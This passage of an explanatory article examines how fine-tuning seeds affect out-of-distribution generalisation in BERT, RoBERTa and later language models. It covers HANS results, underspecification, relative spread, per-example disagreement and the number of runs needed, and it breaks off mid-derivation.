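# Do larger and better-pretrained models generalise more consistently across fine-tuning seeds?

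## What differs when the same model is fine-tuned twice?

A language model is usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains it on a very large body of general text, using a task that needs no human labels, such as guessing missing words. In fine-tuning, someone trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as sorting reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Pretraining is expensive and happens once, after which thousands of people may fine-tune copies of the same model at comparatively low cost.

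Fine-tuning also involves chance. The software shuffles the training examples and fills any new parts of the model with random numbers. The fine-tuning seed is a number that fixes these random choices, so a different seed gives a different run. The seed often matters little on ordinary test data, but on data unlike the training data, two runs that differ only in their seed can give opposite answers to most questions of a certain type. This is a problem for anyone who tests one fine-tuned copy and then relies on another, so it matters whether larger or better-pretrained models depend less on the seed.

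Much of the early evidence concerns BERT, a model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They trained it to recover hidden words and to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. To adapt BERT to a classification task, they added a small layer that turns the model's internal summary of the input into one score per label. This layer starts as random numbers, and fine-tuning adjusts it along with all the pretrained weights. For a task with three labels, the layer adds 2,304 weights to the 110 million pretrained ones in BERT-base, the smaller version.

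Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-large (340 million parameters) was sometimes unstable on small datasets. They therefore fine-tuned it several times with different random seeds, which changed the data shuffling and the new layer's starting values, and kept the best run.

### What the seed controls

The most obvious source of randomness is the starting values of the new layer. The order of the training examples also varies, and it matters because the model changes slightly after every small batch, so the effect of each batch depends on the ones before it. The seed usually controls dropout as well, which switches off a random share of the network's internal signals at each training step (10% in BERT) so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them.

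People who fine-tune larger models often leave the original weights alone and use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains two small matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. *AILoRA* (2025) gives the standard formula:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

Here W₀ is the frozen pretrained m × n matrix, B is m × r, A is r × n, and α is a scaling constant, with r much smaller than m or n. B starts at zero and A starts as random numbers, so BA is zero and the model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one.

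The seed still affects the first step. While B is zero, A receives no gradient, so only B changes. Under plain gradient descent, that change is proportional to −GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, so the first change to the model's weights is proportional to −GAᵀA. This is the update that ordinary fine-tuning would make, multiplied by AᵀA, which confines it to r random directions set by the seed.

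Even recent models can score very differently from one seed to another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to train models of 20 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the initial values of LoRA's A matrix and the order of the data. Two runs scored 76.2% and 76.4% on their Greek benchmark, and the other scored 68.7%. Three runs are too few to show how often such a drop happens. Larger sets of runs are scarce for models this size because each run is costly, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out.

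In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used one seed to set the new layer's starting values and another to set the data order. They fine-tuned BERT-large on four English classification tasks, using every combination of 25 values of each seed for three small datasets and 15 values of each for a larger one, for 2,100 runs in all. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation of accuracy over all runs was 6.9 percentage points. Holding either seed fixed reduced it only to an average of 6.6 or 6.7 points. Results were similar on the other tasks, so neither source of randomness dominates.

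Fixing one seed hardly reduced the spread on RTE, though it would have cut it to about 4.9 points if the two seeds made separate, equal contributions that added up. Most of the spread must therefore come from the particular pairing of an initialisation with a data order, and only a little from initialisations or orders that are good in themselves (though Dodge and colleagues did find a few initialisations that did well on several tasks).

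Something similar happens in pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model per condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when the starting weights and data order both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Almost any small disturbance seems to be enough to make a run turn out differently.

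The BERT-large runs were all scored on ordinary validation sets, so they do not settle what happens on unfamiliar data. Part of the spread on the small datasets came from failed runs that did little better than always guessing the most common label. On the larger dataset, with 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points, so in-distribution scores can be very stable when there is plenty of data. Finding out what else the seed changes requires a test on which models with similar in-distribution scores can perform differently.

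### MNLI and HANS

The test researchers have used most comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The label is *entailment* if the premise implies the hypothesis, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". If the premise is "I live in Carrollton", the hypothesis "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral, since the speaker may rent.

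The usual training set is MNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). The full corpus was built from ten genres of written and spoken American English. Crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three new sentences, one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false. The training set has 392,702 pairs from five of the genres. The "matched" test sets come from the same five genres, so they are in-distribution.

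A model can do well on MNLI without working out what the sentences mean. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) identified three shortcuts that would work well on MNLI and introduced HANS, a diagnostic set on which each of them fails.

| Shortcut: assume that a premise entails... | Pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
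| Lexical overlap: any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent: any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The counts are nested, so the figures for lexical overlap include the other two rows. MNLI does so little to discourage the shortcuts because only 261 training pairs, less than 0.07% of the set, contradict them (last column). A model that got all of these pairs wrong would lose less than a tenth of a point of training accuracy. It could also handle about half of them (133) without learning a better rule, by answering "contradiction" whenever the premise has a negation and the hypothesis has none.

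HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. There are two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance is 50%. People can do the task. On a sample, crowdworkers averaged 76% and linguists 97%, and the crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels. BERT can also learn it, since it reached high accuracy on HANS when 30,000 HANS-like pairs were added to MNLI. Trained on MNLI alone, the one copy of BERT-base that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested did poorly. It scored 0% on sentences with subject and object swapped, where the model must recognise that "the judge called the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer called the judge".

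### One hundred copies of BERT

That 0% came from one run, which isn't enough to conclude that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI ignores who did what to whom. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the fine-tuning 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT-base weights and trained on the same MNLI data for three passes with the same settings. The runs differed only in the starting values of the new layer and the order of the examples.

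On the matched MNLI development set, which was not used in training, the 100 copies performed very similarly. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526.

HANS gave a very different picture, though only in part of the set. Where the shortcuts lead to the right answer, every copy did well. Where the subsequence and constituent shortcuts lead to the wrong answer, nearly every copy did badly, with mean accuracies of 5% and 13%. The copies came apart on the pairs where lexical overlap misleads. Accuracy there ran from 5% to 55%, and the range was wider still within most of the five sentence types that make up the category:

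| Sentence type | Example (the premise does not entail the hypothesis) | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
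| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The swapped sentences are the most striking case because they require so little grammar. A copy that scores 0% on them answers "entailment" every time, as a rule based only on word overlap would. A copy that scores 66% rejects the inference about two thirds of the time, so the two disagree on about that share of the sentences, even though their MNLI scores are within 1.2 points of each other. The 0% in the earlier study was accurate for the one copy tested, but scores vary too widely between copies for one result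 to show how BERT performs in general.

Results on the passive sentences vary very little between copies, but only because almost every copy fails on them, so the small spread is not a sign of reliability.

McCoy, Min and Linzen explain the variation by the shape of the loss surface. This surface is like a landscape where each point is a setting of the model's weights and the height is the error on the training data. Fine-tuning moves downhill from the starting point until it settles in a valley. Using the overlap shortcut adds little error on MNLI, so valleys where the model relies on it are about as deep as valleys where the model uses word order. Small differences in the starting weights and the order of the training data then determine which valley a run ends in.

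A learner with a strong inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well, would end up in the same kind of valley each time. They argue that BERT's bias is too weak for that. They see two ways to reduce the variation: using models with stronger inductive biases, or using training sets that cover more kinds of sentence, which would remove the valleys where a model can ignore those sentences.

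The account fits the results, but the paper offers it only as the likely explanation, and the experiment measured behaviour without examining the loss surface. The account also leaves open where a stronger bias might come from. The most obvious source is a different architecture, but the pretrained weights also bias fine-tuning, since they determine where it starts and which rules are close to that starting point. Better pretraining might therefore provide a stronger bias without a change of architecture.

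### Underspecification

The general name for this is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines it for a whole training pipeline, which includes the model design, the data and the training procedure. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models whose risk, meaning their expected error on data from the training distribution, is about equally close to the minimum. This does harm when those models behave differently on other data, because the pipeline selects models only by risk and so cannot select for the behaviour people want.

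They contrast this with a structural failure, in which the training data favour the shortcut so strongly that the best-scoring model has to use it. Every run should then show the same defect, whereas variation between runs indicates underspecification. BERT's results on HANS seem to show both. The uniform failure on passives could be structural, or it could reflect a bias that all the copies share. The range from 0% to 66% on swapped sentences shows that training on MNLI does not determine how a model handles them.

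D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT-large five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models on MNLI 20 times. Matched MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4% over all 100 fine-tuned models. Accuracy on HANS varied far more, both among fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model and between the five pretrained models. One could not identify the models that did well on HANS from their MNLI accuracy, since the rank correlation between the two was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27.

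### From BERT to instruction-tuned models

BERT is now a small and lightly pretrained model, and its successors differ from it in several ways at once. The closest, RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), kept the architecture of BERT-large, at 355 million parameters, but was trained for much longer, on larger batches and on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. It also dropped the pretraining task of judging whether passages belong together. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) estimates that BERT processed roughly 137 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and RoBERTa 2.2 trillion.

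Raffel and colleagues' model, T5, comes in five sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text. T5 answers an MNLI question by writing the word "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Fine-tuning therefore adds no randomly initialised layer, so the seed affects only data order and dropout. Raffel and colleagues also mixed labelled tasks, including MNLI, into the pretraining of their final models.

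Developers make instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chat assistants, by further training pretrained models on many tasks phrased as requests with suitable replies. These models commonly have billions of parameters, and people often use LoRA to adapt them to a new purpose.

BERT-large and RoBERTa are almost the same size, so comparing them mainly shows the effect of pretraining. Comparing T5 models of different sizes mainly shows the effect of size, because they were pretrained in much the same way. BERT and a modern chat model differ in size, pretraining and what fine-tuning consists of, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

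Average scores have risen along this line of models, but a higher average doesn't show whether fine-tuned copies of the same model score alike. BERT-base gets 19% of the swapped sentences right on average. A stronger model might average 80% because every copy scores about 80%, or because four copies in five score near 100% and the fifth scores near zero. The question is whether larger size and better pretraining reduce the spread between runs, or only raise the mean while the copies that fail still depend on the seed.

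## How can a smaller spread be told from a higher average?

Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so scores have less room to vary when their mean is near either limit. If a set of runs averages 99%, no run can beat the mean by more than one point, and only a few can fall far below it. So a better model often has a smaller spread simply because its mean is higher. To find out whether its runs are more alike than the higher mean alone would make them, one has to compare the observed spread with the largest spread possible at that mean.

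### The largest possible spread

Let X be the accuracy of a run, written as a number between 0 and 1, and let p be its mean across runs. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the mean of X² minus p². Since X lies between 0 and 1, X² is never larger than X, so the mean of X² is at most p. It follows that

variance ≤ p − p² = p(1 − p), and so standard deviation ≤ √(p(1 − p)).

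The standard deviation across runs can be at most 50 points when the mean is 50%, about 22 points when it is 95% and about 10 points when it is 99%. It reaches these limits only if every run scores exactly 0% or 100%.

Relative spread is the observed standard deviation divided by the limit:

relative spread = standard deviation / √(p(1 − p))

The relative spread is 0 if all runs score the same and 1 if some runs get everything right and the rest get everything wrong. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, a random run's answer to a random test example has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The squared relative spread is the share of that variance that comes from differences between the runs' overall scores.

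In the experiment with 100 copies of BERT, the swapped sentences had a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. The limit at that mean is 39 points, so the relative spread is 0.43. The passive sentences had a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 point, which gives a relative spread of about 0.1. But that mean and standard deviation are rounded, and the unrounded values could give anything from 0.04 to 0.21. When the mean is close to 0% or 100%, relative spread is a ratio of two small numbers, so one or two unusual runs can change it a lot.

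### Runs that fall into two groups

Relative spread still reduces a set of runs to one number, so it doesn't show how their scores are distributed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) treats the scores of repeated runs as a mixture of failures and successes. Suppose a share q of runs learns the intended rule and scores 95%, while the rest rely on a shortcut and score 5%. The mean is then 0.05 + 0.90q. The standard deviation is 0.90√(q(1 − q)), the gap between the groups multiplied by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q.

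| Share of runs that learn the rule (q) | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest possible | Relative spread | Chance that two runs are in different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.9% | 9.0 points | 23.6 points | 0.38 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 45.0 points | 50.0 points | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 27.0 points | 34.7 points | 0.78 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 94.1% | 9.0 points | 23.6 points | 0.38 | 2% |

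The mean rises down the table, while the spread rises from 9 points to 45 and then falls back to 9. Someone who compared a model at q = 0.5 with one at q = 0.99 would conclude that better models vary less, but someone who compared q = 0.01 with q = 0.5 would conclude that they vary more.

Relative spread also rises and falls, but only because the groups score 5% and 95%. If they scored 0% and 100%, it would be exactly 1 for any q between 0 and 1, however rare the failures. Relative spread therefore measures how sharply runs differ, given their mean. Finding how often runs fail requires looking at the individual scores.

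Zhao and colleagues found such groups, and larger models did not always have fewer of them. In one experiment they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, with random numbers. They then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. At 0.5 billion parameters, the copies split into two clusters, one near 0%, where the models failed to give a valid answer, and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. At 1.5 billion parameters, on the same mixture, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher.

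In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. The three-layer models applied neither rule systematically, and their scores formed a single cluster around 70%. The six-layer models nearly always settled on one rule, and the seed determined which, so most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

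Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' loss, a continuous measure, to check whether the clusters came from accuracy counting each answer as right or wrong. They still found more than one cluster on both tasks. The two experiments show that a larger model can either remove a split between runs or create one. They don't show how common such splits are in ordinary fine-tuning of an intact pretrained model, which neither experiment tested.

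BERT's copies fit the two-group model only loosely. If one group scored 5% and the other 95%, a mean of 19% would imply a standard deviation of about 33 points, but the observed one was 17. No copy scored above 66% on the swapped sentences. Many copies seem to have learned the rule partly, or to have applied it only to some sentences.

### Examples that change together

The spread also depends on the test set. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of accuracy into two parts to show why. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run answers example i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy on N examples is the sum of the Cᵢ divided by N. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of terms, including each term paired with itself. The covariance of Cᵢ with itself is just its variance, and every other pair appears twice,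 so

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first part is what the variance would be if each example were right or wrong independently of the others. The variance of a single Cᵢ is at most 1/4, so this part is at most 1/(4N) and becomes negligible on a large test set. The second part is positive when runs that get one example right tend to get others right. It does not shrink as the test set grows, because the number of pairs grows as N².

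Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with ten seeds on MNLI and SNLI, a similar dataset, and estimated both parts on many test sets. The table gives the square root of each part, in percentage points, so the parts add up to the total only after squaring.

| Test set | Examples | Total spread | Independent part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
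| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| EQUATE (reasoning about quantities), natural text | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, synthetic text | 8,318 | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

On MNLI the independent part makes up more than half of the variance. On HANS it makes up less than 1%. (The total for HANS is far below the 17 points for swapped sentences because it averages over many sentence types on which the runs barely differ.)

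These figures also give an estimate of how often two runs differ on a single example. Squaring the independent part and multiplying by N gives the average variance of a single example, and doubling that gives the chance that one run is right and the other wrong. This chance is about 6% on both MNLI and HANS. So the copies of BERT differed on about the same share of examples in the two sets, but their scores varied six times as much on HANS because the answers changed together there.

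HANS behaves this way because its sentences come from templates. Sentences from one template share their grammar and differ only in their words, so a run that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest. If a test set had 1,000 sentences from a single template, and half of all runs had learned the construction, each run would score near 0% or near 100%, and the standard deviation across runs would be about 50 points. With 1,000 unrelated sentences, each of which half the runs get right independently, it would be 1.6 points. Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS examples and found strongly correlated blocks along the template boundaries.

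The same ten copies of BERT show this contrast between the two halves of EQUATE. The spread is 0.66 points on sentences from real sources and 3.47 on synthetic ones. The halves also differ in difficulty (BERT averages 60% on one and 39% on the other), so templates may not explain the whole gap.

The large spread on a template-built set is real, since the runs differ in whether they have learned the construction. But a thousand sentences from one template provide little more evidence about a run than a handful would. So models' spreads can be compared only on the same test set.

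Templates are also not the only cause of large spreads on unfamiliar data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, worked with image classifiers and asked how much of the observed variance reflects real differences between runs. If a test set is a random sample, the independent part is mostly noise from its limited size. The variance of the runs' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on unlimited data of the same kind, can then be estimated by

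(N/(N − 1)) × (total variance − independent part).

Jordan applied this to 1,000 classifiers trained with different seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs had an observed standard deviation of 0.118 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.034 points. On sketches of the same kinds of object, that estimate was 0.257 points, more than seven times as high. The sketches were not generated from templates, so moving to unfamiliar data can make runs differ even when the test examples are not templated.

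The correction can also change a comparison between models. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a small dataset to recognise paraphrases. The observed standard deviations were 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After correction they were 0.21 and 2.08, which raised the ratio between them from 2.8 to about 10. The data were in-distribution, and Jordan attributes the difference to unstable training of BERT-large.

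### Disagreement on single examples

Two runs can have the same score and still make different mistakes. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) describes two runs that are both 60% accurate but give the same answer on only 20% of the examples. Their per-example disagreement, the share of examples on which they give different answers, is 80%, although their scores are equal. In general, disagreement is at least the difference between the two scores and at most the sum of the two error rates.

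The same study fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Accuracy was 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Pairs of runs still disagreed on 5.2% of the questions on average, and both runs were wrong on another 12.3%, so most of the errors were shared.

Whether 5% is a lot depends on the error rate, since runs that are nearly always right can rarely disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that disagreement equals error, on average over runs, if the runs taken together are calibrated. Calibration means that the share of runs choosing a label matches how often that label is correct. For example, among sentence pairs that 70% of runs label "entailment", 70% should be entailments.

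The proof is short when there are two labels, A and B. Take all the examples that a share s of runs labels A.

- Two random runs disagree on such an example if one chooses A and the other B, which has probability 2s(1 − s).
- By calibration, a share s of these examples really are A, and on those a run is wrong with probability 1 − s. The remaining 1 − s are B, and on those a run is wrong with probability s. The overall error rate is s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s).

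The two rates are equal for every value of s, so they are equal over the whole test set, as if the correct label were the answer of one more run.

Jiang and colleagues found that average disagreement between runs nearly equals average error for image classifiers tested in-distribution. In one experiment, runs that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and an average disagreement of 30.7%. If a larger model has lower error, its runs should therefore disagree less, even if nothing else about them has changed. Lower disagreement is evidence of greater consistency only if the drop is larger than the lower error would predict.

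Calibration has a similar effect on the spread of in-distribution scores. Jordan proved that when calibrated runs on a two-label task have nearly the same true accuracy, the expected variance of their accuracy on a test set of N examples is about (error rate)/(2N). With 10,000 examples, cutting the error from 10% to 5% reduces the expected standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.16 percentage points. The formula closely matched the observed variance on 511 tasks that Jordan made by dividing ten kinds of image into two groups. So a slightly smaller spread on ordinary test data may reflect only higher accuracy.

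Fine-tuned language models can depart from calibration even in-distribution. On BoolQ, RoBERTa runs disagreed about a third as often as they were wrong. The 100 copies of BERT disagreed on 6.9% of MNLI examples and had an error of about 16%. All of them were wrong on the same 5% of the set, which calibration rules out because a label that no run chooses should never be correct. The copies may share so many mistakes because they start from the same pretrained weights, and mislabelled test examples would add to the number. Jiang and colleagues also expected pretraining to make runs disagree less, but disagreement often equalled error in their pretrained image classifiers, even on new kinds of image.

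Out of distribution, the equality between disagreement and error fails badly when all runs use the same shortcut, because they then agree on the wrong answer. The BERT runs were right on only 1% of the passive sentences in HANS, so two runs could disagree on about 2% at most, far below their 99% error. Over the whole of HANS, the figures from Zhou, Nie and colleagues imply a disagreement of about 6% and an error of 38%. Disagreement on a diagnostic set can therefore be low whether or not the runs have learned the rule.

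Disagreement can also be higher than the error. In the two-group model with q = 0.9, if all examples are equally hard and have two possible answers, a run is wrong on 14% of them on average, but two runs disagree on 24%. This is because about one pair in five has a run from each group.

With images, the equality held for some changes of style and failed for others. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four styles and tested them on all four. With pretrained models, the equality failed when classifiers trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when classifiers trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

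Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argued that the result is of little use for estimating error on unfamiliar data. They trained 25 image classifiers and found that calibration worsened as disagreement rose, and was worse still on a shifted test set. Checking whether disagreement matches error on new data therefore requires checking calibration there, which takes correct labels, and with those one could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It doesn't affect the question here, since diagnostic sets come with labels, but it does mean that error and disagreement have to be reported together.

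### How many runs it takes

An estimate of spread from a few runs is very uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, and n runs have a sample standard deviation s, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten runs, 95% of that distribution lies between 2.70 and 19.02, so the 95% interval for σ goes from √(9/19.02) = 0.69 times s to √(9/2.70) = 1.83 times s.

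| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | How many times larger one estimate must be than another to differ significantly (5% level, same number of runs each) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.29 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 1.2 |

Over ten runs, BERT's spread on HANS was 1.51 points, which is compatible with a true spread of 1.0 to 2.8 points. With ten seeds per model, a comparison of two model sizes will detect a halving of the spread only about half the time, and will usually miss a reduction of a third.

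Most studies have ten runs or fewer. Zhou, Nie and colleagues used ten per model. Zhou, Savova and Wang used five, and they cite Steven Bethard's survey of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which relied on a single fixed seed.

These intervals assume normal scores, and they greatly overstate the precision of the estimate if runs fall into two groups. At q = 0.99, the true standard deviation in the two-group model is 9.0 points. There is a 90% chance that ten runs will include no failures, in which case the estimated standard deviation will be zero. If exactly one run fails, the estimate will be 28 points. At q = 0.9, there is still a 35% chance that ten runs will include no failures.

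Studies with few seeds will tend to report that the spread has disappeared when failures are uncommon but not yet negligible. If ten runs out of ten succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 26%. A hundred successes out of a hundred would lower that limit to 3%.

### Three hypotheses

There are three main possibilities for what happens to the runs as models become larger or better pretrained.

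| Hypothesis | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| The spread shrinks | Falls, even where the mean is well below 100% | Falls |
| Only the mean rises | Changes in step with √(p(1 − p)) | Stays about the same |
| The spread rises, then falls | Is highest in the transition range, where some runs learn the rule and others don't | Usually highest there too |

If the spread shrinks, runs with different seeds generalise more similarly, and testing one copy reveals more about the others. If only the mean rises, a typical copy is better, but the seed still matters as much as the average score allows. If the spread rises and then falls, improving a model moderately can make its copies less predictable before further improvement makes them more predictable.

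Comparing two models is not enough to explain a drop in spread. The spread could be declining steadily, it could have risen before it fell, or the mean could have moved closer to 100%. The best evidence would come from at least three model sizes, or three amounts of pretraining, on a test that nearly every run of the weakest model fails. The pattern may also vary by test, since the same runs can be near the floor on passive sentences and in the middle of the transition on swapped ones.

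Even relative spread cannot separate the last two hypotheses when every run scores either 0% or 100%, because it stays at 1 while the standard deviation rises and falls. The individual scores are then better evidence, since they show the two groups and how many runs are in each.

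## Does better pretraining at a similar size reduce the spread?

The closest comparison is between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. Both have twelve layers of the same design, and RoBERTa-base is only slightly larger, with 125 million parameters to BERT-base's 110 million. The main difference is that RoBERTa was pretrained for much longer and on ten times as much text.

*Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability* (Diender, 2023) compares 30 copies of RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on MNLI with different seeds, with the 100 copies of BERT-base from McCoy and colleagues. On MNLI itself, RoBERTa averaged 86% and BERT 84%, and neither varied much between runs. On HANS, RoBERTa did much better on most of the sentence types where the shortcuts fail. Its runs varied less than BERT's on some of these types and more on others.

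### Thirty copies of RoBERTa

HANS has fifteen sentence types on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows ten of them, starting with those BERT handled best. The relative spreads are calculated from Diender's rounded means and standard deviations.

| Sentence type (the premise does not entail the hypothesis) | BERT: mean, standard deviation | RoBERTa: mean, standard deviation | Relative spread, BERT | Relative spread, RoBERTa |
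|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 45%, 15 points | 67%, 8 points | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41%, 18 points | 83%, 5 points | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Conditional clause: Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 41%, 12 points | 60%, 10 points | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Relative clause | 33%, 14 points | 77%, 6 points | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Subject and object swapped | 19%, 17 points | 91%, 6 points | 0.43 | 0.21 |
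| Reported clause: The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 17%, 8 points | 54%, 9 points | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject: The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 12%, 7 points | 50%, 7 points | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Relative clause on the subject: The author that avoided the doctor slept. → The doctor slept. | 7%, 4 points | 46%, 9 points | 0.16 | 0.18 |
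| Adverb: Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | 6%, 4 points | 17%, 10 points | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Passive | 1%, 1 point | 18%, 10 points | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On the other five types, both models averaged 10% or less, with standard deviations of at most 3 points. RoBERTa still averaged at least 89% on every type where the shortcut gives the right answer, so its gains did not come from a general shift towards answering "non-entailment".

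RoBERTa's standard deviation was about half of BERT's or less on four types (conjunctions, prepositional phrases, relative clauses and swapped sentences). Conjunctions are the best evidence that the runs became more alike. RoBERTa's mean of 67% leaves almost as much room for variation as BERT's 45%, so the standard deviation would have been about 14 points if only the mean had changed, but it was 8.

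On the swapped sentences, the worst RoBERTa run (67%) scored higher than the best BERT run (66%). That run was 24 points below RoBERTa's mean and accounts for roughly half the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 4 points.

On passives and adverbs, by contrast, both the standard deviation and the relative spread were higher for RoBERTa than for BERT. Individual RoBERTa runs scored anywhere from 1% to 41% on passives. Even allowing for rounding, the relative spread on passives rose from at most 0.21 for BERT to at least 0.24 for RoBERTa. BERT's runs had nearly all failed on passives, but with better pretraining some runs got these sentences right, so the scores began to depend on the seed.

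The results for reported clauses and relative clauses on the subject come closest to fitting the hypothesis that better pretraining raises only the mean. RoBERTa's mean was 37 to 39 points higher than BERT's, while the relative spread was nearly the same.

Relative spread fell on all seven sentence types where BERT averaged more than 10%, and rose on the three where it averaged less. This would be expected if the spread rises and then falls as a model improves, with each type at a different stage. However, two models are not enough to show both a rise and a fall on any single type.

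The results also don't fit the simplest version of that hypothesis, in which each run either learns a rule or doesn't. RoBERTa averaged 50% on sentences like "The managers near the scientist shouted", but its runs all scored between 34% and 67%. The runs seem to have partly learned the construction, all to a similar degree.

With 100 runs of one model and 30 of the other, a difference in standard deviation is statistically significant if the ratio is about 1.4 or more, assuming normally distributed scores. The four large falls are significant, as are the rises on passives, adverbs and relative clauses on the subject. The changes on the other three types are too small to be significant.

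### Agreement on single examples

Diender also describes RoBERTa as more sensitive to the seed than BERT. This refers to how often runs agreed on individual examples, which Diender measured with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of examples on which two runs agree, averaged over all pairs of runs. C is the agreement expected by chance if every run answered at random but kept the same overall proportions of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MNLI, kappa was 0.76 for BERT and 0.63 for RoBERTa.

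These values seem to treat each answer simply as right or wrong. BERT's runs chose the same label on 93.1% of examples, and with three roughly equally common labels that would give a kappa of about 0.90. If answers count only as right or wrong and the mean accuracy is p, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², so

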